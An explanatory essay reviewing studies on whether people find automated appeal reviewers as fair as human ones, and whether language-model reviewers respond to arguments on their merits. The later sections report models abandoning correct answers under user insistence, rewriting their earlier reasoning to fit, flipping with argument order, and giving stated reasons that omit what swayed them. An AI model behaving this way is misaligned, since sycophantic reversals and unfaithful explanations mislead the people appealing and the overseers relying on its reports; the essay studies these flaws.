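People who appeal may expect a human reviewer to listen, understand, bend the rules, feel some sympathy and have the power to change the result. A machine that met all these expectations would do just as well, unless people want the reviewer to be human regardless.

Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied how fair 267 people found a decision about a loan. They separately varied whether a human oversaw the system and whether the applicant could contest the result. Being able to contest the decision made it seem fairer, but adding a human supervisor had no detectable effect. In this case, people seem to have cared about being able to challenge the decision and little about whether a person oversaw it.

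But the human in that experiment supervised the system rather than reviewing its decisions, and stepped in when the system had low confidence in its answer. An applicant might reasonably expect little from such a person. Wang and colleagues suggest the human's role as one reason their result was so different, since their job seekers read that the human "decides".

A later experiment by Yurrita and colleagues did find an effect. They interviewed 21 people who let out their homes to holidaymakers, then showed 223 people a scenario in which a city used software to look for illegal holiday rentals. Either the software decided alone or a human was involved as well. People judged the software and human together to be more able, more benevolent and to have more integrity than the software alone. It made no clear difference whether the software followed fixed rules or estimated probabilities, or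 whether its data were public.

Yurrita and colleagues then used mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of one factor's effect on another passes through a third. The human's effect on fairness ratings seemed to pass through perceived ability and integrity, but not through perceived benevolence, even though people thought the arrangement with a human was kinder. This is some evidence that people value the human for competence and principle, qualities they might one day believe a machine has. A well-known weakness of the method is that the researchers could randomly assign people to an arrangement with or without a human, but could not randomly assign their opinions of the human's ability. Someone who likes human decision-makers may rate them as both abler and fairer, with neither opinion causing the other.

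Choice experiments and the studies by Lyons and colleagues share a related problem. Even when researchers tell people that they can speak to either a human or an automated reviewer, people may still expect the human to understand more or be easier to persuade, and choose the human for that reason. A preference that remains after researchers have equalised every feature shown on the screen may therefore come from differences that people imagined.

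To separate the two wishes, an experiment would have to make those expectations the same for both reviewers. Researchers could tell the loan applicant that the human and automated reviewers will both read the doctor's letter, discuss it for as long as the applicant likes, and have the same authority to approve the loan, and that both change the same 30 per cent of decisions. An applicant who still chose the human would be choosing something other than influence. None of the experiments described here does this. Those by Lyons and colleagues and by Yurrita and colleagues make it likely that much of the preference concerns what people expect a human to allow, but nobody has yet measured how much of it would remain if they expected the same of an automated reviewer.

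Even that experiment would ask people about an imagined appeal. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their job seekers could not turn down both systems, and that every feature was free, whereas a real appeal takes time and effort and may fail. People imagining an appeal also have no income at stake. Someone who could lose a month's wages might take the fast automated answer or insist on a human, and a survey can't easily predict which.

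People may also put up with a system they object to. On five-point scales, the job seekers rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 on average, but their intention to apply to employers that use it averaged 3.24. About 8 per cent doubted that such hiring was legitimate and intended to apply anyway. An employer that receives many applications therefore can't infer that the applicants accept its procedure.

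Seeing the options side by side may make people more likely to prefer a human reviewer. Yurrita and colleagues describe a study by Nagtegaal that compared a purely human decision-maker with a human who used an algorithm's advice. For complex tasks, people preferred the combination only when they saw both arrangements, not when different people each judged one. All the choice experiments presented the options together, which draws attention to the difference between them. Most real appellants deal only with the reviewer the lender provides, and form their opinion from how that reviewer treats them.

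## Whether people feel heard by an automated reviewer

The students in the 1990 voice experiment valued having a say even when it came too late to affect the decision, but they were speaking to a person. A loan applicant who explains an illness on a lender's website may not get the same benefit if only software will read the explanation.

However, people often treat computers as if they were people. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) describes research by Clifford Nass and others in which people applied social rules to computers despite knowing that the rules did not fit. For instance, people rate a computer more gently when that computer asks for the rating than when a person does. If this habit extends to hearings, a chance to speak to a machine should make its decision seem fairer.

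### A say over the workload

Hellwig, Buchholz and colleagues (2023), in *Let the user have a say*, tested this on 138 people who dealt with a system themselves. The participants monitored temperature scales, and the system decided how many scales each would watch in the final round. Some participants could tell the system how many they wanted, while the others could not.

People who had a say thought the system was fairer. Those who thought it was fairer also tended to trust it more and be more satisfied with the job.

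This resembles the 1990 experiment, in which someone else also set the target for a task. But every participant dealt with a machine, so the result can't show whether a human listener would have done more good. It also can't separate the value of being heard from the hope of a lighter workload.

Paul Hellwig and two colleagues compared human and computer decision-makers in two further studies, summarised in Universität Bielefeld's *Artikel zur Bedeutsamkeit von Voice im Kontext automatisierter Entscheidungen erschienen* (2025). In each study, 108 participants read a short scenario about a decision at work. Either a person or a computer made the decision, and the employee either could or could not express a view. Having a say increased trust, job satisfaction and satisfaction with the process, whether a person or a computer decided.

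These studies had only about 27 people in each of the four groups, so they could reliably detect only a very large difference between speaking to a person and speaking to a computer. They are decent evidence that having a say helps in both cases, but weak evidence that it helps equally.

Having a say made people more satisfied because they felt more in control of the decision. This fits the theory that appellants want to influence the result, but it should also worry them, because a comment box could give an applicant a feeling of control even if the lender's software used none of the comments. Applicants may lose that feeling if they find out, though. Chen and colleagues cite a finding by Derek Avery and Miguel Quiñones that speaking up made a procedure seem less fair when people had little chance of affecting the outcome.

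### A hearing before a robot judge

The largest test of a hearing before a machine comes from two experiments by Chen and colleagues. In September 2020 they recruited 1,710 people, chosen to resemble the American population, and gave each one a story about a man called John Smith, in which the decision always goes against him. In one version John wants a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudged lens, in another he asks for bail after police find four pounds of marijuana in his car, and in a third he awaits sentencing for manslaughter.

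The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm made the decision, whether John had a hearing, and whether the decision was easy to follow. The story described both the human and the algorithm as highly accurate. Decisions that were easy to follow used a flowchart that anyone could retrace, while the others were too complex to describe in simple terms. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. In March 2021 the researchers repeated the experiment with 5,086 people, using only the bail story.

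| Change to the procedure | Effect on fairness, first experiment | Effect on fairness, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| John has a hearing | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| The decision is easy to follow | +0.305 | +0.295 |

The first row shows the fairness gap, which is how much less fair people rate the same procedure when a machine decides. The gap is about half a point on a seven-point scale. A hearing offsets roughly half of it, and so does a decision that people can understand. In the second experiment, the two together raise fairness ratings by 0.582 points, almost exactly as much as the algorithm lowers them.

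An algorithm that held a hearing and decided in a way people could follow did about as well as a human who did neither, a result Chen and colleagues call "algorithmic offsetting". But a human who did both still did better than the algorithm.

The comparison is still realistic for many appeals. A lender may be able to afford either an employee who reads the file without speaking to the applicant and sends an unexplained refusal, or software that takes the applicant's account and shows how it reached its answer. On these figures, applicants would find the two about equally fair. But if the employee also phoned the applicant and explained the decision, applicants would find her review fairer than the software's.

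Chen and colleagues also tested whether a hearing raises ratings less for an algorithm than for a human. In the first experiment, it raised the human's rating by 0.47 and the algorithm's by 0.13. This difference was not quite statistically significant, so they made the second experiment large enough to have a good chance of detecting it. In that experiment, a hearing raised the human's rating by 0.36 and the algorithm's by 0.23, and the difference was again not significant.

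They conclude that people do not regard a hearing before an algorithm as meaningless, and the data support that. The data show less clearly that people value it as much as a hearing before a human. Results in both experiments favored the human hearing, though the margin of error in the second ranges from people valuing the algorithm hearing slightly more to valuing it about a third of a point less.

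John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm used them to judge his credibility and emotions. The story mentions no questions or reply from the algorithm, so John could speak but had no dialogue. A system that asked when the illness began and whether the applicant had returned to work might make people feel more heard, or might irritate them by imitating concern. Participants answered in 2020 and 2021, before most people had talked at length with a chatbot, so they would have had little experience to help them imagine such a conversation.

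Participants in the groups without a hearing read that such hearings sometimes happen, that John did not get one, and what it would have let him explain. Spelling out the loss probably made it feel worse, which would inflate the measured effect of a hearing. But about a fifth to a quarter of participants later misremembered whether John had a hearing, which would make the measured effect too small.

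### Accuracy counts for more than sympathy

Chen and colleagues examined whether people rate the machine as less fair because they think it can't listen. Participants rated whether John would have felt he had a good chance to make his case, whether the decision-maker understood his perspective, and whether it considered all the relevant facts. They also estimated how often it decided correctly. Chen and colleagues then used mediation analysis, as Yurrita and colleagues did in the holiday-rental survey, to estimate how much of the fairness gap each belief accounted for.

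The chance to speak accounted for 2 per cent of the gap, understanding for 12 per cent, thoroughness for 27 per cent and accuracy for 29 per cent. People had read that the algorithm was very accurate, but many evidently did not believe it.

If these estimates are right, applicants mainly worry that an automated reviewer will get the case wrong or overlook something. Evidence of its accuracy might then reassure them more than a warmer tone would. Chen and colleagues think the gap could even reverse for questions with a checkable answer, such as whether a payment arrived.

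However, participants rated fairness before they answered the other questions, so some may have rated the algorithm less accurate because they had just called it unfair. As in the holiday-rental survey, a trait of the participants may also have influenced both answers. The researchers adjusted for trust in legal authorities but could not rule out other traits.

Yurrita and colleagues found a similar pattern when they interviewed landlords. Some wanted a chance to argue with someone who would care about the answer. One said that even if owners sometimes lie, officials should "give the owner a chance to at least defend and argue". Another wanted to speak to someone "that can understand what I'm afraid of". The researchers classed such remarks under benevolence, the decision-maker's goodwill. Yet in their later survey, perceived ability and integrity, but not benevolence, seemed to explain the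 human reviewer's effect on perceived fairness.

The two results may be compatible. An interviewee with an hour to talk can picture a dispute in detail and think about how it would feel, whereas a survey participant rates a brief description of a city's procedure. Someone in a real dispute probably thinks more like the interviewee. The survey also described how the city would decide to send a first warning letter, so participants had no conversation to rate.

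### Refusals that explain themselves

Applicants can judge from the reply letter whether anyone considered their case. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, studied such letters with 4,250 people, recruited to match the German population in age, gender and education. Each participant read three refusals, in which a public authority turned down an Afghan asylum seeker who wanted to move to a reception centre near his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place for her daughter, and a student who had applied for a master's degree in psychology.

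Either an official had signed the letters or they said that the decision was fully automated. The researchers also varied what the letter said by way of explanation:

- nothing beyond the refusal;
- a sentence saying only that the authority had applied the relevant regulations;
- the general criteria for such decisions;
- the criteria and the reason this applicant had failed, for example that the chosen daycare centres were full;
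- the criteria and what would have changed the result, for example choosing centres further from home.

People rated both the decision and the applicant's treatment on seven-point scales, and the researchers averaged the two. Human decisions scored higher under every kind of explanation, but the gap was only about 0.2 points with either of the two explanations that addressed the individual case, compared with more than 0.47 with the others. The gap was smaller because reasons about the individual case raised ratings of automated decisions more than ratings of human ones. Saying why the applicant had failed raised the rating of an automated refusal by 1.22 points and that of a human refusal by 0.82.

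These effects are much larger than those of the hearing in the American experiments, though the scales and stories differ too much for an exact comparison. An automated refusal that explained why the applicant had failed scored about 0.64 points higher than a human refusal with no explanation, so applicants might well prefer the explained refusal even though it comes from software.

Perhaps readers assume that an official who signs a letter has looked at the case, but need evidence that software has. This would explain why the general criteria, which could go into every letter unchanged, did so little to narrow the gap. Henning and Langenbach did not test this explanation.

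The result also varied by setting. With individual reasons, the gap shrank to less than 0.1 points for the university place, but only to between 0.26 and 0.36 for daycare. In the daycare case, people also preferred to read why the mother had failed rather than what she could have done differently. A suggestion that she should have applied further from home may have sounded like blame.

Even the sentence about regulations, which gives the applicant no information, raised fairness ratings by 0.30 points for automated decisions and 0.39 for human ones, so a lender could improve its ratings slightly by adding such a sentence.

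None of the letters answered an argument, because the applicants in the stories had not made one. "Your income fell by a third" is an individual reason for refusing the loan. "You say that you have recovered, but the letter does not show that you are back at work" responds to what the applicant said, and the applicant could reply by sending a payslip. Henning and Langenbach have shown that the first kind of reason helps when a machine makes the decision. A dialogue requires the second kind, which might help more, but their experiment did not estimate its effect.

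### A human who barely looks

A lender that does not want to improve its software could add a person instead. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, tested this in two experiments with 7,651 participants, again using sentencing, bail and arbitration. The experiments compared decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, and by a human who consulted the algorithm's recommendation but kept final authority, as in combined review.

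People again rated the algorithm as less fair than the human. Adding a judge with the final say removed the gap, even when the judge gave the case minimal scrutiny. The researchers varied whether the judge's review was thorough or brief, according to NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, a notice for a seminar about the research.

The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. According to NJB, Black participants also saw less difference between human and robot courts in the first place. This may be because people who expect less from human judges are less reassured when one appears. That explanation is a guess, though there is evidence that some American judges treat people of different races differently. Whatever the cause, a lender that looked only at average ratings would miss the customers whom a human reviewer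 reassures least.

Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. Nominal oversight also saves money. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 appeals a year and pays reviewers $40 an hour. Spending half an hour on each appeal costs $200,000, while spending two minutes costs about $13,000. If applicants rate both as equally fair, a lender that cares only about ratings has no reason to spend the other $187,000. Two minutes may be too short to find the false missed payment, and the lender could not detect this from the ratings.

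People sometimes do respond to how much the human does. Henning and Langenbach cite an earlier study by Yoan Hermstrüwer and Pascal Langenbach, who both also worked on the 2026 experiments, in which more human oversight of automated public decisions increased perceived fairness. Each participant in the 2026 experiments judged only one procedure, so nobody compared a brief review with a thorough one. An applicant can sometimes tell the difference from the reply. If the refusal repeats the false entry and never mentions the bank statement, the applicant has good reason to think that nobody looked at the statement.

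In an experiment by Yurrita Semperena and colleagues, adding human oversight to a loan decision made no detectable difference to fairness, which seems to contradict the 2026 result. By their calculation, the data were about seven times as likely if oversight had no effect as if it had one, which is evidence against an effect. Oversight also slightly lowered ratings of how consistent and unbiased the process was.

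The most likely explanation is again the human's role. The employee in the loan experiment only supervised the system, whereas the human in the 2026 experiments had the final say in every case. The human in the holiday-rental survey also decided whether to send each warning, and people viewed that arrangement more favorably too. These results suggest that people view a process more favorably when a human makes the decision, almost regardless of the effort involved, but little or no more favorably when a human only supervises. The studies also differ in other ways, including size, so this is an inference from a few cases.

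### An appeal that leaves people without a voice

Of these experiments, the one by Yurrita Semperena and colleagues comes closest to comparing automated and human review. Participants read about Kim, whose bank had refused a loan for a house or a holiday. In one version, Kim could not appeal. In another, Kim could object and send new information, and the same system would reconsider the application. In a third, a person with no earlier involvement would make a completely new decision, using only the information Kim had already given.

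Both kinds of appeal made the procedure seem fairer than no appeal, and there was no significant difference between them. But only the machine would consider new evidence, so the result doesn't show that people did not mind whether a human or a machine heard the appeal. If people value both a human reviewer and the chance to add evidence, the two preferences could have cancelled out. Half of the participants had also read that an employee oversaw the system's uncertain decisions and would oversee the new decision.

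The human in this experiment could not have used the loan applicant's bank statement, while the machine might have.

The fairness ratings combined answers to seven questions, including whether Kim could state a view and whether Kim could influence the outcome. The answers to those two, on a scale from −3 to 3, look much worse than the overall result:

| Option open to Kim | Kim has a voice | Kim can influence the outcome |
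|---|---|---|
| No appeal | −1.84 | −1.69 |
| Same system reconsiders, with new information | −0.81 | −1.21 |
| New human decides, with the old information | −0.65 | −1.30 |

An appeal helped, but on average people still disagreed that Kim had a voice or any influence. Appeals raised the overall fairness rating mainly because people agreed that appeals made decisions easier to correct. So a procedure can be rated fairer while people still think that nobody is listening. Most of the other experiments report fairness but not whether people felt heard, so their fairness ratings don't show that people did.

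The human reviewer did score better on one item, whether the procedure upheld ethical standards. The researchers had not planned that comparison, and with so many items to compare, one such difference could easily arise by chance. In written comments, 75 of the 267 participants asked for more human involvement, whether or not their version already had a human overseer, and 47 wanted Kim to be able to discuss the decision with someone. But 47 said that leaving humans out would make the process faster, which would let Kim explore other options sooner.

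### Reading about a hearing and having one

In the story, Kim never appealed, and nobody read what Kim had to say. Participants learned that an appeal was possible and then rated the procedure. The other experiments have similar limits, so evidence about actual appeals is missing.

| Study | Did participants speak for themselves? | What was being decided? | Whom did it compare? |
|---|---|---|---|
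| Hellwig and colleagues, 2023 | Yes, to a system | Their own workload | Machine only |
| Universität Bielefeld, 2025 | No, they imagined it | A matter at work | Human and machine |
| Chen and colleagues, 2022 | No, they read about John | Refund, bail or sentence | Human and machine |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | No, they read about a case | Arbitration, bail or sentence | Human, machine and both together |
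| Henning and Langenbach | No, they read letters | Three refusals by public bodies | Human and machine |
| Yurrita Semperena and colleagues | No, they read about Kim | A loan, with or without a right to appeal | Machine with or without a human overseer; system or human on appeal |
| Yurrita and colleagues | No, they read about a city's procedure | A warning about a holiday rental | Machine with or without a human |

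Only participants in the laboratory task had a machine listen to them, and the topic was temperature scales. No study in the table had people argue their own case to a machine after a refusal, so none compared that with arguing it to a human.

The refund story in the 2022 experiments somewhat resembles an appeal, because an arbitrator takes a fresh look at the dispute after the shop has twice refused John by email. Algorithmic arbitrators scored 0.35 points lower than human ones, and a hearing added 0.46 points, averaged over both kinds of arbitrator. Neither effect differed reliably from that in the criminal cases. This is mildly encouraging for automated appeals, but a company representative had turned John down, so he had no particular reason to distrust machines.

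The loan applicant has already seen an automated system make a mistake, so the fairness gap in appeals may well be wider than half a point. The lender could narrow the gap by using a visibly different system for the appeal, or by showing the applicant that it has corrected the record.

The finding most likely to carry over to appeals is that people prefer having a say before a machine to having no say. It appears in the laboratory task, the small studies of decisions at work and both large American experiments. The value of individual reasons should carry over too, because a rejected appellant receives the same sort of letter that the German participants read. For both findings, the direction of the effect is safer to rely on than its size. Nearly all the decisions in these stories went against the person concerned, so the results apply better to appellants who lose than to those who win.

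It would be wrong, however, to expect a cursory human review to reassure real appellants as it reassures people reading a vignette. Those readers know only that a judge reviewed the case briefly, while an applicant knows what was in the doctor's letter and can check whether the answer deals with it.

The vignettes about John and Kim also cannot show what applicants would choose to say, because the researchers decided that in advance. A real applicant might tell software about an illness that would be embarrassing to describe to a bank employee, or might leave it out because explaining it to a program seems pointless. If people give the two kinds of reviewer different accounts, the reviewers will be deciding different cases, even if their written procedures are alike.

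## Whether automated reviewers respond to arguments on their merits

### Running the score again

The cheapest automated review is to run the lender's model a second time. A simple scoring model adds up points for each field in the application, so the total changes only if somebody changes a field. Suppose the missed payment recorded in error lowered the applicant's score by 4 points. When the lender deletes it, the score rises from 55 to 59, but the lender still refuses the loan. The application has no field for the doctor's letter, so the letter doesn't affect the score, however persuasive it is.

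This kind of review responds fully to corrected data but not to argument. It has the advantage that flattery and persistence can't affect the result. An employee could account for the illness by entering the applicant's income from before it began, which might raise the score above 60. But the employee would then be deciding the appeal by choosing which income to enter, with the model only calculating the total.

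A language model can read the letter and the applicant's explanation of why a past illness should count for less. Unlike a simple calculation, it can also miss a good argument or accept a bad one. A test has to check for both errors, because a reviewer could avoid the first by granting every appeal or the second by refusing every appeal.

### Telling a model that it is wrong

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, looked for both faults by asking eight language models multiple-choice questions about common sense, logic, medicine and academic subjects. Each model reasoned its way to an answer. They then took questions on which a second model had answered differently, and used the second answer to challenge the first. The first answer was right in roughly half of these cases, and the challenge was right in the rest.

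Kim and Khashabi tested whether eight models would abandon an answer when given a second model's full reasoning for a different one. When the reasoning came as a follow-up message from a user, the models switched to the new answer 56.1 per cent of the time on average. When the researchers showed them both answers side by side and asked which was more accurate, the models chose the new answer only 43.6 per cent of the time. The arguments were the same, so the models were responding partly to being contradicted. All of the models except GPT-4o mini gave way more often in conversation.

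A message that said what the answer should be, without giving reasons, changed the model's answer 84.5 per cent of the time, more often than messages that gave reasons.

The wording mattered a great deal, though. A more formal message that also gave only an answer succeeded 24.1 per cent of the time. Tone may not explain the whole difference, because the formal message also told the model to take its earlier analysis into account. A lender can use this result, since it controls how its software passes an applicant's words to the model. It could put the applicant's statement inside a request to weigh that statement against the file. The model would then be less likely to agree automatically, but the applicant would lose the chance to address the reviewer directly.

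The merits had some effect, since every model changed wrong answers more often than right ones under every kind of challenge. Kim and Khashabi also had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, score the reasoning on both sides of 319 disagreements on a 25-point scale. When a model changed its answer, the challenger's reasoning had scored 0.89 points higher on average, and when it kept its answer, its own reasoning had scored 2.58 points higher. The differences varied widely around these averages, so the quality of an argument was a poor guide to whether it would succeed in a particular case.

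When the models gave way, they seldom apologised, and they distorted or dropped their earlier reasoning to fit the new answer. An applicant could therefore receive a fluent explanation of why the loan is sound after all, even though nothing had changed except the applicant's insistence. Tasioulas's objection to reasons that a machine adds after a decision applies to approvals as well as refusals.

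### How many appeals have to be right

A reviewer that gives way too easily may still do more good than harm if most of the people who appeal are right. To find out how many have to be, let p be the share of appealed decisions that are wrong. Let F_i be the chance that the reviewer changes a decision that was incorrect, and F_c the chance that it changes one that was correct. The reviewer puts right a share pF_i of all the appealed decisions and spoils a share (1 − p)F_c, so:

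net gain = pF_i − (1 − p)F_c

The reviewer breaks even when the net gain is zero. Collecting the terms in p gives p(F_i + F_c) = F_c, and therefore:

break-even share = F_c / (F_i + F_c)

If the share of appealed decisions that are wrong is below this threshold, the lender would make fewer mistakes by rejecting every appeal unread. The table applies the formulas to the average results from Kim and Khashabi's eight models. The last two columns show the net number of decisions the reviewer would improve per 1,000 appeals.

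| How the model met the challenge | F_i | F_c | Break-even share | Net gain if 20% are wrong | Net gain if 50% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side with the first answer | 55.7% | 31.1% | 36% | −137 | +123 |
| Follow-up with full reasoning | 66.4% | 45.2% | 41% | −229 | +106 |
| Follow-up with a bare assertion | 92.9% | 75.7% | 45% | −420 | +86 |
| Formal follow-up with only an answer | 31.7% | 16.4% | 34% | −68 | +77 |

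With 200 wrong decisions among 1,000 appeals, the reviewer in the first row corrects 111 of them but also overturns 249 of the 800 decisions that were right. The reviewer in the last row has the lowest break-even share because it rarely changes anything. It also leaves more than two-thirds of the wrong decisions in place, so a low break-even share isn't enough to recommend a reviewer.

The value of p depends on who appeals. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. If 60 per cent of those 100 and 20 per cent of the other 900 appeal, the lender receives 60 justified appeals and 180 unjustified ones. So 25 per cent of the appealed decisions are wrong, which is below the break-even share in every row of the table.

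These calculations treat wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals as equally bad, but an applicant who has lost a home over a false entry would consider a wrongful refusal worse. If a wrongful refusal is w times as bad as a wrongful approval, the break-even share becomes F_c / (wF_i + F_c). If w is 3, the share falls to 16 per cent for side-by-side judging, 18 per cent for full reasoning and 21 per cent for a bare assertion, so all three would be worth having in the example with 240 appeals. A lender worried about bad loans might choose a w below 1 and reach the opposite conclusion.

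The averages also combine models with very different results. In side-by-side judging, the break-even share was about 25 per cent for GPT-4.1 but 43 per cent for GPT-4.1 nano, a smaller and cheaper model from the same family. An organisation that chose its reviewer on price could easily end up with GPT-4.1 nano.

These percentages are a poor basis for forecasting the results of loan appeals. The questions were multiple choice, and Kim and Khashabi deliberately used ones on which models disagreed. The models also had only competing arguments to go on, whereas a reviewer of a loan appeal can check a bank statement. A lender would need to measure F_i and F_c itself, using the same kind of known-answer files that can test human reviewers.

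### Two advocates and one judge

An argument about a past illness may have no agreed answer. Suttle and Lillis studied disputes of that sort, using 15 appeal court cases in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Suttle and Lillis then gave the facts and one argument from each side to 20 model judges and had each pick a winner. Some of these judges were the same model set to reason more or less.

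Nobody could mark these decisions right or wrong, so Suttle and Lillis measured how much the choice of advocate mattered. They assigned the advocates to the two sides at random. If a judge paid no attention to the arguments, any advocate should win about half the time against any other. Persuadability is the distance from that half. For two advocates who win m1 and m2 of n trials against each other, it is:

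persuadability = |m1 − m2| / 2n

If an advocate wins 75 trials out of 100, persuadability is (75 − 25) / 200, or 0.25. It can range from 0 to 0.5.

Averaged over all pairs of advocates, persuadability ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the better advocate won between 58 and 70 per cent of the time. When the strongest advocate met the weakest, it won between 63 and just over 90 per cent of the time. For the largest commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, the range was 66 to 79 per cent. An applicant who writes poorly therefore has reason to worry about facing a lender that writes well. The applicant could have a language model draft the appeal, but the lender might have a better model.

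An automated judge can score low on persuadability without exercising independent judgement. In Suttle and Lillis's study, GPT-5 nano on its minimal reasoning setting had the lowest average persuadability, but it changed its decision in 58 per cent of trials when given the same two arguments in reverse order. Choosing at random would have produced a change in 50 per cent. The advocates' skill had little effect on the model because it could hardly tell their arguments apart.

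Every judge reversed some decisions when the order changed. The result flipped in 14 to 17 per cent of trials for GPT-5.1 and 16 to 18 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The lowest figure was 11 per cent, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Suttle and Lillis used in this test because Google had withdrawn Gemini 3 Pro. Eight of the set-ups also consistently favoured one position in the order. Mistral Small, for example, chose the party it read about first only 35 per cent of the time.

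Some flips would have happened even if the arguments had stayed in the same order, because language models vary from run to run. With no arguments to read, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its larger reasoning budget gave its usual answer 97 per cent of the time. Two such runs would disagree at most about 6 per cent of the time, so the order of the arguments probably explains most of its 18 per cent flip rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer only about 90 per cent of the time, and that much variation could account for all of its 11 per cent flip rate.

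Turning down the setting that controls a model's randomness does not fully prevent inconsistent answers. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) cites a test by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme of three earlier models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5. With the setting at zero, some of the models still gave inconsistent answers to as many as half of the legal questions.

A lender could reduce the effect of order by running every appeal twice, once with the applicant's case first and once with its own, and sending any appeal where the results differ to a person. If 15 per cent had conflicting results, a person would review 150 of every 1,000 appeals. That person would not necessarily decide them better, since conflicting results suggest a close case, but the applicant would have someone to argue with. In an April 2026 lecture, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI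 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner gave this as his reason for leaving close calls to people: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

Suttle and Lillis also tested whether the judges were responding to legal substance or to style. They had an advocate argue against a copy of itself that had seen the real lawyers' arguments. The better-informed copy won more often in all eight match-ups, so substance made some difference, but it won only 51 to 68 per cent of the time.

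Other results are harder to defend as responses to merit. Advocates who made more separate points did better before all four Qwen set-ups and worse before Gemini 3 Pro. An applicant with a third, weaker argument about the illness could not know whether to include it. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and, like the judge models, ranked GPT-5.1 as the best advocate, but the models ranked GPT-4o last and neither graduate did. The graduates disagreed with each other on 80 of the pairs, so their judgments are a weak standard for evaluating the models.

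### Showing the reviewer its own refusal

The trials with two advocates differ from an appeal because the judge had no earlier decision to defend. In an appeal, the lender must choose whether the system that made the original decision should also hear the appeal.

Suttle and Lillis tested this with one-sided arguments. They first had each model decide a case from the facts alone, then gave it an argument for the opposite result. In one version, they put the facts and the argument in a new prompt that didn't mention the model's decision. In the other, they gave the argument as a reply in a conversation that included the decision. The table shows how often some of the models changed sides. Where a model had two reasoning settings, the figures are for the higher one.

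| Model | Argument in a new prompt | Argument after its own decision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 74% | 46% |

Suttle and Lillis expected the earlier decision to anchor the models and make them harder to persuade. This happened with GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek 3.1, but the Claude models became easier to persuade. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, which they say results from training models to be helpful. They think hearing two advocates largely removes the problem, because the model then has no single person to agree with.

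If a lender let an applicant reply in the same chat where the model had refused the loan, the applicant would have a much better chance than with a fresh prompt if the model were Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a somewhat worse chance if it were GPT-5.1. The earlier refusal adds no information about the illness, so it should be irrelevant, and neither change reflects the merits. Real judges had split on the cases tested, so the results can't show which version gave better decisions.

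This is a good reason to give the appeal to a reviewer that has not seen the refusal. Appellants already tend to want someone who will decide afresh, and human reviewers can anchor on a first decision too. With an automated reviewer, this could be as simple as opening a new conversation with the same model. Kim and Khashabi similarly suggest that people who want to correct a language model should start a new session and ask it to compare the two answers. A new conversation would not fix errors that affect both reviews, such as those caused by a false record.

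A fresh reviewer still needs to know why the lender refused so that it can test the applicant's answer to those reasons. The lender could submit its reasons as one party's argument, alongside the applicant's, rather than as a decision the reviewer had already made. The applicant would then face an opponent, and how well the lender writes would affect the outcome.

A reviewer is harder to protect from pressure when it talks with the applicant, for example to ask when the illness ended, because most of Kim and Khashabi's models gave way more easily in conversation. One model could hold the conversation and a second could decide the appeal from the transcript and the lender's reasons. The applicant would get a response to every point, but not from the model that decides. None of these experiments tested this arrangement, so it is unknown whether the second model would resist pressure preserved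 in the transcript.

### Sympathy and precedent

In the war crimes experiment, federal judges were more lenient towards a sympathetic defendant, while GPT-4o, released in May 2024, mostly followed the earlier ruling. Posner and Saran first published that comparison in January 2025. They have since repeated it with newer models, and the results make models' resistance to sympathy look less dependable.

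GPT-4o had worked from summaries of the longest documents, but several newer models could read everything. Posner and Saran found that the defendant's character affected four of the eight set-ups that did so. Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic defendant on both of the randomness settings they tried, GPT-4.1 favoured him on one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher towards him on one. Gemini 3 Pro was unaffected on both. Posner and Saran suspect that the summaries had removed the subtle details that made the defendant sympathetic, so GPT-4o may have been unaffected partly because it never received those details.

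Following precedent was more common, but not universal. In one setting, GPT-4.1 tended to go against the earlier ruling, upholding the conviction more often when the ruling supported reversal.

Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o less rigid by instructing it to decide as a legal realist, a judge who weighs morality and practical consequences as well as rules. In the version where a sympathetic defendant faced an unfavourable precedent, it still upheld the conviction every time, but now cited policy and justice to defend that result. An applicant appealing to such a reviewer might get a thoughtful letter about recovering from illness and still receive the same refusal.

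The defendant's character did influence GPT-4o's answers when Posner and Saran asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar instead of as a judge. Its written reasons, like those of the human judges, never mentioned this influence. The University of Chicago Law School reports that Posner, in his lecture, called this one of the obstacles to replacing judges with AI, because it isn't clear that a model's stated reasons produced its decision. An applicant who received GPT-4o's reasons could have answered all of them without addressing the influence of the defendant's character.

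### When the law supplies an answer

The war crimes case was unusual, and the earlier ruling did not bind the judges. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran used a more ordinary dispute, which Klerman and Spamann had already given to 61 federal judges. A passenger is seriously injured in a car accident, and a court values her pain, disfigurement and similar losses at $750,000. Nebraska law would let her recover all of it, but Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000. The judge must decide which state's law applies.

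A Wyoming court must use the law of the state where the accident happened, while a South Dakota court must use the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to be the state where both the passenger and the driver lived. The researchers varied the court, the location of the accident and whether the passenger or the driver seemed more sympathetic. Each judge also read a legal memorandum for each side.

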